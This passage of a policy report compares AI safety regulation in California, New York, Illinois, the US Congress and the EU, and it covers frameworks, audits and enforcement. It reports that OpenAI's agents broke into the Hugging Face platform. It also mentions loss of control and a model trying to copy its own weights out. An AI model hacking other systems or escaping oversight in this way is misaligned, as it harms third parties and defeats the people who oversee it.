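OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and had explained its reading in the safety report released with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

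The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the necessary autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. The group also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, another advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

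The factual half of the dispute is hard to settle from outside because OpenAI chose the concept, the substitute tests and the experts who interpreted the results. In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI credits the model with "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". That seems to conflict with the claim that the model lacks long-range autonomy, but doesn't refute it, since a task can be long by the standards of coding assistants and still fall short of whatever OpenAI means by long-range. In an ordinary civil case, the attorney general would have to prove the breach. SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the company only when an employee has shown that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment.

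The legal question depends on how a court reads an unclear framework. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar exception for failing to comply with the framework. So if the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief that it didn't would not be a complete defence, though it might reduce the penalty. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. Without one, a company gains from ambiguity in its own framework.

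OpenAI could also have made the Midas Project's case much weaker by adding "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to its framework before the release and publishing the change with its reasons. The model and its safeguards would have been exactly the same. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called a violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little: a company adopts a plan of its choice, may change it, and must not violate it or lie about it.

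When Nolan asked about the allegation, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Its public actions against OpenAI that autumn concerned other events. In early October, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, including the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. His office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

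In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI gave misleading assurances about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". No court has yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that the company has worked constructively with Bonta's office.

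The lawsuit's general theories have an advantage over a claim that depends only on a framework. A company's promises are useful evidence that it misled people, but testing that endangers outsiders can be a nuisance even if the company never promised to test safely. Birch, which promised almost nothing, could also face a nuisance claim.

### Trusting the companies and verifying what they say

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies, not as a guarantee of safe models. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this evidence eases what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under the law, as they describe it, the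 state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they hold most of the expertise, and to disclose the evidence behind it so that public bodies can check their claims.

Birch's poor framework has some value as a source of evidence, since the legislature can learn from it that a large developer tests its models for one afternoon. Lawmakers could then write their own minimum standard. The case for SB 53 is therefore stronger as a first step than as a permanent arrangement. Ziosi and colleagues themselves think it should not be the last step. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

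But the value of the evidence depends on how well it is checked, and the statute provides few ways to check it. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries that the companies write, but has no right under the statute to enter a company, run a test or see the full assessment behind a summary. The attorney general can issue subpoenas, but the lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that this may be slow. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. This is one side's account of a contested investigation, but it concerns one of the largest developers and a well-known incident that the state had strong reason to pursue.

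Ziosi and colleagues believe that the level of detail required in a framework is one of the design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. A company that must describe how it "approaches" a topic can comply with a paragraph or with twenty pages. More detail would help the attorney general prove a breach and help outsiders compare companies. But a more detailed framework would also go out of date sooner, which is partly why Anthropic dropped its precise testing requirements in 2024.

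A regulator could require detail about procedure while leaving the technical methods open. Each framework would have to state which dangers the company tests for, what result triggers safeguards, who decides and what events force a new assessment. This would make the company's commitments more definite and easier to enforce, but they could still be weak, because a precise threshold can be lenient. Making them stronger would require rules about their substance.

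Three people joined organizations with a stake in SB 53 after finishing their work on *Trust but Verify*. One member of the report's writing group now works for Anthropic and another for California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group now works for OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, but readers may still want to consider them when weighing its sympathy for the law.

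### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois soon copied California's model. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which also requires an independent audit.

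These differences mostly affect what happens after a company has made its promises. A shorter deadline gets information to officials sooner, and a higher penalty makes a breach more expensive, but neither makes Birch's framework stricter. The Illinois audit would make it easier to discover that Alder had cut its testing short, but an auditor who compared Birch's conduct with its framework would find no breach.

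A company that operates in all three states has to satisfy three statutes, but it can probably do so with one framework that meets the most demanding version of each duty. The states don't have to agree on how safe a model should be, because each statute refers to the company's own framework. That makes the design easy to copy, which is one reason it has reached Congress.

### The federal proposals

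On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would stop states from enforcing their own laws on AI development for three years. Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism for this idea, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the pause could displace all three state laws on frontier developers.

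In exchange, the draft would create federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and bring in independent organisations to verify companies' work, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also permanently establish in law CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI systems. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) invited comments before any formal introduction, and the draft never became a bill in this form.

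In July the two representatives turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, borrows much of SB 53's language, including the duty to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and keeps the 30-day period for explaining material changes. But it differs from SB 53 on the point that separates Alder from Birch.

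The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, covering every topic on the statutory list. The Under Secretary would review these requirements at least once a year. A company could still write and revise its own framework, but not below the federal minimum. Birch's afternoon of testing would be lawful only if the Under Secretary allowed it. The bill doesn't settle how strict the minimum must be, so depending on the official, the rules could be demanding or could require no more than Birch already does.

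The bill also uses different tests for who is covered. To count as a large frontier developer, a company would need more than 50 million dollars in revenue and at least a billion dollars in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A laboratory that earned 60 million dollars and spent 1.5 billion in that time would therefore have to publish a framework, although California would treat it as a smaller developer. To count as "very large", a developer would need more than 5 billion dollars in revenue and at least 10 billion in spending.

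Every large developer would have to pay for an annual audit of whether it follows its framework. A very large one would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

Unlike SB 53, this sets a standard from outside the company, but it may permit a great deal of risk. If a model is likely to bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $20 billion. On a simple reading, the benefits outweigh the risk and the model passes, even though few people would accept that chance of such a disaster. The definition sets no upper limit on the probability of catastrophe and has no rule for cases in which the developer's customers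 benefit while strangers bear the risk, so the regulations would have to address both gaps.

The FRONTIER Act would close some of SB 53's gaps. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with cyber weapons, so a human hacker's use of a model can count. Developers would have to report theft of model weights and loss of control even if no one was hurt. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The bill's ban on false statements is weaker than SB 53's. It covers only what a developer knowingly puts in a transparency report, whereas SB 53's also covers misleading claims about following the framework, wherever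 the company makes them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours from having grounds for a reasonable belief |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |
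| Who can sue | State attorney general | State attorney general | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Framework duty begins a year after enactment at the earliest |

In exchange, states would lose much of their own authority. Rep. Lori Trahan describes a ban on "new substantive obligations" concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law it targets. The summary does not mention a three-year limit. Generally applicable laws would remain in force, which seems to leave room for lawsuits like California's nuisance claim against OpenAI. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive incident reports and enforce the federal duties, though a state's case would have to pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violation.

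Whether the public gains from this exchange depends heavily on the minimum requirements, which nobody has written. If the Under Secretary sets a high minimum, a single federal rule would protect the public more than three state laws that let companies choose their own level. The states will have lost the power to do better if the minimum is low. Congress might also have barred states from regulating much of the subject by the time a legislature wanted to go beyond company frameworks and set a safety standard for frontier models.

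Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored H.R. 9925. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further step by early September. The bill could still become law after the November 2026 elections, because the Congress considering it sits until 3 January 2027. If it has not become law by then, it lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

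## The European code of practice: company frameworks with publicly set minimum contents

Developers write their own safety frameworks in the European Union too, but the EU's AI Act imposes duties that don't depend on what a company has promised. A public code of practice sets out what a framework should contain if a company wants to use it to show that it meets those duties. Birch would have trouble showing this with a framework that promised one afternoon of testing.

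### From the AI Act to a company's own document

Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A risk is systemic if it comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could have a significant, widespread effect in the EU, for example on public health, security or fundamental rights. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, these developers must do four things:

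1. evaluate their models with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them;
4. give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI adds details missing from this list, such as how long to test a model and which thieves to guard against. It contains ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. A company that signs the code must write a framework, carry it out and keep it up to date. It must also give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving the framework.

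The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. This presumption does not depend on revenue, so the young laboratory that escapes California's main duties because it sells very little would have all four duties in Europe, though the Code allows small companies simpler reports. The AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it, as METR explains in its comparison of the laws.

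The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and the European Commission is reviewing the threshold.

### What a signature proves

Article 55 lets a company rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but signing the Code does not prove compliance. The Commission can still find that a signatory's testing or security was inadequate. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, have a stronger effect. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the Commission must start by assuming that the company complies with the requirements the standard covers. No such standard exists yet for these models.

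The Code is not binding (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025), but companies have practical reasons to sign it. The Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories and focus on whether they keep their commitments. It must also take those commitments into account when it sets a fine.

Twenty-six companies signed the code soon after publication, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. It has the same four duties as the other companies and can choose its own methods of meeting them, but it must persuade the Commission, without a ready-made list to point to, that these methods are "alternative adequate means of compliance".

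The Commission may also give a code "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act doesn't specify how this would affect a company that has refused to sign.

The European Union enforces companies' promises less directly than California does. Suppose Alder again releases a model after three weeks of testing when its framework promised four. In California, the broken promise is itself a violation. The Commission can fine a developer for infringing the Act, but neither the Code nor a company's framework is part of the Act, so the Commission would have to show that three weeks of testing fell short of Article 55. Alder's promise would be good evidence of that, and so would the Code, which gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

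Birch is in a worse position than Alder. It could keep every promise in its framework and still infringe Article 55, because an afternoon of testing falls far short of the state of the art.

### The minimum contents

Signatories must assess four risks for every covered model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
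- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Companies must also look for risks the code does not list, using a structured process that covers public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. This goes beyond what most companies had promised voluntarily. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists manipulation, for example, and few companies had committed to looking for unlisted risks.

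For each of the four risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. In its framework, the company must also describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. A regulator that receives these estimates may learn months ahead that a developer expects to build a more dangerous model.

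Outside evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, must test the model. The evaluators must be financially and managerially independent of the company, and the company must give them adequate time, information and access, including, where appropriate, access to a version with the fewest safeguards. A company can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

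These exceptions came out of a long argument. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, companies objected that the Act itself doesn't require outside evaluation. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on technical safeguards, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The duty to get outside evaluation survived in a somewhat reduced form. A developer could avoid it by making a half-hearted search for evaluators, though the Code gives an example of a proper search, a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

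The framework must also describe who is responsible for what. The Code separates overseeing risk management, managing the risks, monitoring how well they are managed, and assuring the board that the arrangements are adequate. A company can comply by, for example, assigning the monitoring to an executive who does not run research or product development and therefore has less to lose from a delayed release. Google DeepMind's brief governance section would need much more detail to comply.

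### The model report and the model specification

A signatory must write a report on each model for the AI Office before placing the model on the European market. In the report, the company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. It must also include the test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its score. Officials can ask for more samples. The company generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

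Officials see much more of a signatory's framework and model reports than the public does. The signatory must publish only a summary of them, and only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. A watchdog such as the Midas Project would find it harder to check a company if it could read only such a summary. California gives outsiders more to check than the code does, but its officials have fewer means of checking it themselves.

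The model report must also contain a second kind of internal company document, the model specification, which states how the company intends its model to behave. The Code requires it to cover the principles the model should follow, how to rank conflicting principles and instructions, and the topics on which the model should refuse to help. The company must also include the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user writes anything.

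A specification helps officials work out what went wrong. Suppose a tester gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous virus easier to spread. If the specification lists this as a topic to refuse, the training or the filters failed, and the company needs to fix them. If it doesn't, the model may have done what the company intended, and officials should question the company's intentions.

Under the Code, companies still choose how their models should behave, within any limits other laws set. The Code doesn't set the principles a specification must contain, and it doesn't treat every departure from the specification as a breach. But once a company has told the AI Office that its model should refuse a request, it can hardly argue that complying with the request was harmless.

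### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

The company makes the first decision on whether a model's risk is acceptable. It sets the criteria, explains why they keep the risk acceptable, and applies them with a safety margin for errors in its tests and failures of its safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has taken measures to make the risk acceptable. It may have to withdraw a model that is already on the market.

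Suppose Birch signs the Code and sets its next biological risk tier at the ability to design and produce a new pandemic virus without human help. This tier is measurable, describes an ability, and lies well beyond what Birch's models can do. Birch therefore declares the biological risk acceptable. The tier meets the Code's formal conditions but is poorly justified. The Code's description of the risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for people who want biological weapons, which a model could do long before it could make such a virus on its own.

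The AI Office can contest Birch's decision. The Act allows the Commission to request documents and information, obtain access to the model for its own evaluation, and request measures from the developer. If Birch refuses, it risks a fine, which it can challenge before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Officials would have to base their case on broad standards such as "appropriate" and "state of the art", because the Code sets no probability or death toll at which a risk becomes unacceptable. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require them to adopt "at least the state of the art".

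The Code defines "best practice" as what the developers of these models accept as best, so the standard would be low if they all tested badly. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Officials can therefore hold a company to a method that university researchers have shown to work, even if no competitor uses it. To do so, they need enough expertise to know about the method and to defend it against objections from the company's specialists.

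The AI Office also has to work quickly, because a company doesn't need its approval to release a model. The company must submit its model report by the time of release. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version without delay. Braithwaite wanted officials to approve a company's rules before they took effect, whereas European officials may still be reading the company's reasons when millions of people are already using the model.

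In a statement published with the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs of the chapter called for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit and 200 across its AI Act team. They also warned that existing staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI.

### Protecting model weights in Europe and California

The two systems differ clearly on weight security. California requires a large developer to describe how it secures its unreleased weights and to do what it has described. Birch could meet this requirement by writing that it gives access to employees who need it and reviews the list of who has access from time to time, and then doing so.

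Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Under the Code, each company sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out, and the Code sets the minimum that goal must cover.

| | California's SB 53 | European Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers to guard against | The company chooses | At least insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million; a model that tries to copy itself out counts as an insider |
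| Measures | The company describes its own | A list, including a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption of at least 256 bits, and a check at least every six months on who has access |
| Doing something else | The company changes its framework and publishes its reasons within 30 days | The company may use another measure that achieves the same objective, and must justify it to the AI Office |
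| Theft of the weights | The company must report it if somebody dies or is injured as a result | The company must report it within five days of learning of it |

Birch's two sentences would not meet the European minimum. Birch would have to keep the register, encrypt the weights and run the checks, or show that other measures work equally well. The Code lists specific security measures, which a bare reference to a RAND security level would not do. As for RAND's guidance and other relevant standards, a company need only explain how far its security matches them.

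The outside group that the Code describes is much weaker than a foreign intelligence service. A company must also prepare for "other expected threat actors" given what its models can do, but the company again decides first whether a hostile state is one of them. A model needs none of this protection if it is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, since a thief would gain little.

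### How much of this companies already did

In a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Stelling and colleagues compared companies' published frameworks with the Code's safety and security measures. CSIS reported that the study found a great deal of alignment. Companies had already announced many of the same practices, so it is hard to argue that the Code as a whole is unworkable. But a company's framework can cover the same topic as the Code without being as demanding, as the frameworks' low scores against the 65 criteria suggest.

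The overlap also helps explain why so many companies signed. According to CSIS, the Code, the US state bills and the companies' own policies developed together, and many of the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups contributed to each. The Code's drafters took the idea of a framework from company practice and used that practice as evidence of what developers can reasonably do. They also added duties that many companies had not accepted, such as assessing manipulation.

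CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the chapter could serve as a minimum standard of practice and shape what governments elsewhere expect of developers. Companies that already follow it in Europe would find it harder to tell another government that the same measures are impossible.

### The drafting and the companies' access to it

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and did not pay them. A public consultation received 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. The experts published three drafts and took comments on each. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act.

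Critics complained that the companies had better access than other participants. Developers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs, while others could usually speak to the chairs live only at four large meetings, where few got a turn. Anyone could send written comments, and the chairs were free to meet others who asked.

Article 56 of the Act provides a formal basis for involving developers more closely than others. It allows the AI Office to invite them to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other experts "may support the process". Developers also have to carry out the duties, and they know their models best. These are good reasons to consult them closely, but the worry remains that private meetings let companies weaken the rules that will bind them.

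The companies had no veto over the text. The chairs did not need a consensus, and they kept outside evaluation in the code despite the companies' objections. The companies had a reason to cooperate, because the Commission could have written common rules itself if the process had not produced an adequate code. But they also had some bargaining power, because a voluntary code that none of the leading developers signed would have been a failure for the Commission.

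Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the companies gained from their access. They can see from the drafts that a duty became narrower, but not which conversation caused the change. Until July 2030, the chairs need the AI Office's written agreement to disclose details of the drafting.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had to meet their duties under Article 55 since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as METR notes. During that first year, the Commission could not fine companies that ignored them.

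The maximum fine is now 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. It would find that much harder to treat as a cost of doing business than California's maximum of a million dollars per violation.

The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a company for breaking the Act's substantive rules, failing to answer a request for information, giving an incomplete or misleading answer, or refusing access to a model. If a developer answered the Commission in the way California's attorney general says OpenAI answered him, the Commission could fine it for that answer without proving that its model was unsafe.

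The Commission does not appear to have imposed any fines under Article 101 so far. A fine in the first weeks would have been surprising, since the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. Until it decides a contested case, developers will not know how much evidence it expects for a claim that a risk is acceptable, or how willing it will be to reject a company's own judgement.

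## Internal controls, auditors and board committees as legal duties

The European Commission can demand a developer's documents and test its models, but it has few people to do so. California's attorney general has had to issue subpoenas to get information. When a government has too few inspectors, the legislature can require companies to pay someone else to check them. The White House accord of September 2026 relies on such checks, but so far they have only been promised.

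### The accord's four layers

Each signatory promised four things, in the wording reproduced by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*:

1. to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems;
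2. to empower an internal team to ensure that these controls are "operating as intended" and that problems get fixed;
3. to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls operate as intended;
4. to designate an independent committee of the board that oversees all this, receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

An internal control is a routine meant to ensure that something happens as intended and that somebody finds and corrects failures. For example, an AI developer might use a filter as a safeguard to block dangerous requests. The control would be a routine in which one person checks each day that the filter is on and another has to act if it is off.

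Banks and other large companies often organise such work by the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, revised in 2020. The first line is the people who make the product and manage its risks. The second is risk and compliance specialists, who advise and monitor the first line and challenge its decisions. The third is internal auditors, who report to the board on whether the other two do their jobs. In an AI company, engineers would run the filter and risk specialists would decide how often to test it. An internal auditor might read the logs for fifty randomly chosen days and tell the board that the filter had been off on three of them.

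Schuett (2023) applied the model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI*. In a later article, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, he argued that internal audit, the third line, could find risk practices that don't work, inform the board more accurately than management does, and give whistleblowers a place to report concerns. He also warned that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. Recognising them is hard in a field where developers disagree about good practice.

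The accord's first layer covers the first line and probably much of the second. The external auditor and the board committee stand outside the lines, as they do in the Institute's model. The internal team is harder to place, because the accord's fourth layer mentions "internal" auditors, which suggests that the team belongs to the third line, but the second layer also has it ensure that problems get fixed. If the team repairs a control, it will later have to audit its own work. The accord also doesn't require the team to be independent of the executives who want to release the model. A statute would have to require that independence and give the team a direct route to the board.

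The third layer leaves even more open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the gaps are clear in the accord's text. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also sets no common testing method and leaves standards to regular meetings of the signatories. Crowell & Moring think those meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

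The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could also let a developer avoid an audit. A model evaluation examines what a model can do, while an audit examines whether the company follows its rules and whether its controls work. A developer might hire biologists to test one model and count that as its external assessment, even though nobody from outside had checked whether its monitoring covered the models its own staff were using.

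### Whether a control works and whether it is enough

Auditors distinguish between whether a control operates as written and whether it is well designed. Suppose Alder promises in its framework that a filter will run on every request and block at least 99 per cent of 1,000 test requests for help with biological weapons. An auditor samples the year's logs and finds that the filter ran on every request she checked. She repeats the test and the filter blocks 990 requests, so the control operates as written.

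Whether a filter that blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests is good enough depends on how much harm the other 1 per cent can do. If people ask the model for 100,000 fraudulent emails a month, criminals receive 1,000. Each one does limited harm, and the company can close accounts and improve the filter.

Even one useful answer about biological weapons may be too many. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, and someone who makes 300 has about a 95 per cent chance. Real attempts aren't independent. The risk is higher if people reuse and share wordings that work, and lower if the company suspends accounts after a few blocked requests. Alder's 99 per cent figure is therefore not enough to tell whether its system is safe.

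The test is also a sample, so ten failures in 1,000 are compatible with a true failure rate of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. Even with no failures in 1,000, the true rate could be about 0.3 per cent, because after *n* tests without a failure the 95 per cent upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one request in 100,000 gets through, the auditor would need about 300,000 tests without a failure, and the result would apply only to requests like the ones she tested.

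An auditor can tell from logs and repeated tests whether Alder kept its promise, but not how much risk the public should bear, which somebody has to decide first. An auditor who checks only the company's own document therefore has no grounds to object to Birch's afternoon of testing. The accord has the same weakness, since "as intended" most naturally means as the company intended.

### What Congress did for accounting controls

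The main precedent for writing internal controls into law is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom had reported false accounts. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing it in 2000 and about $27 million for other services, so Andersen could lose a lot of income if it upset Enron.

US law has required listed companies to keep adequate accounting controls since the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act added a requirement that management publish a yearly assessment of those controls, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify the company's financial reports, and either one risks a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison for wilfully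 certifying a false report. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects their work and can punish them.

| | White House accord | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the controls | An internal team checks them; no executive has to certify them | Management, in a published yearly assessment |
| What the auditor measures them against | Whether they operate "as intended" | A recognised control framework, with reliable accounts as the aim |
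| Who hires the outside auditor | Not stated | A board committee of independent directors |
| Other work the auditor may do for the company | Not stated | No bookkeeping, design of financial systems or internal audit, among other services |
| Who checks the auditor | Nobody | The oversight board |

The accord's board committee resembles the audit committee in Sarbanes-Oxley but has fewer stated duties. It oversees the work and receives reports, but it isn't explicitly responsible for choosing the auditor or setting the fee. That could let the chief executive replace the auditor, which would give the auditor a reason to please the chief executive.

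Research on the costs and benefits of section 404 has produced mixed results. In 2009, the Securities and Exchange Commission put the average yearly cost of complying with the section at $2.33 million for companies that needed an auditor's opinion, down from $2.87 million before regulators simplified the rules in 2007. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared small companies just above and just below the size at which the section applied. Those above it reported earnings more cautiously, but paid higher audit fees and on balance lost market value. Congress later permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the auditor's opinion.

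Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They compared these savings with two costs of the exemption: $719 million in lower earnings at companies that failed to disclose ineffective controls, and $935 million in market value declines that were delayed because investors didn't know about the problems. The estimates depend on a model of which companies were hiding weaknesses, but they suggest that an outside auditor's opinion on controls can be worth more than it costs, even at small companies.

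Money would hardly be an obstacle for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue. Delays and access to its trade secrets would probably concern it more.

The opinions themselves are often wrong. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) found that, among companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, only a minority had reported the weaknesses at the time. The oversight board's inspectors reported that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, so the figure overstates the problem across all audits. Still, these failures occurred in a profession that has long experience and is subject to inspection.

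Accounting also had several things in place by 2002 that AI still lacks. Accountants had shared rules for what correct accounts look like, and since 1992 most of them had used the same framework for judging controls, from a group of professional bodies known as COSO. The profession had exams, licences and many trained people. It also got feedback on its work, because false accounts tend to be discovered when a company runs short of cash, and investigators can then see which audits failed.

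No comparable measure exists for whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, as the companies' differing thresholds show. The American accountants' institute and the company AIUC now offer a combined examination of AI agents with quarterly retesting, which Desai calls promising. It gives auditors criteria to test against, but a customer checking whether an agent is reliable needs less assurance than a state checking whether a model could help cause a pandemic.

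If Congress copied section 404 for AI, executives would have to sign for their safety controls and could no longer plead ignorance when one was found switched off. That would be useful, but the auditor's opinion would be much less so until someone wrote the criteria for it. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in November 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A listing brings a company's accounting controls under Sarbanes-Oxley, but the act has no equivalent requirement for controls on the company's AI models.

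### Who may audit, and who licenses them

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires an outside audit. An audit's value depends on what the auditor certifies, how independent she is, what she can see and how much of her report is public.

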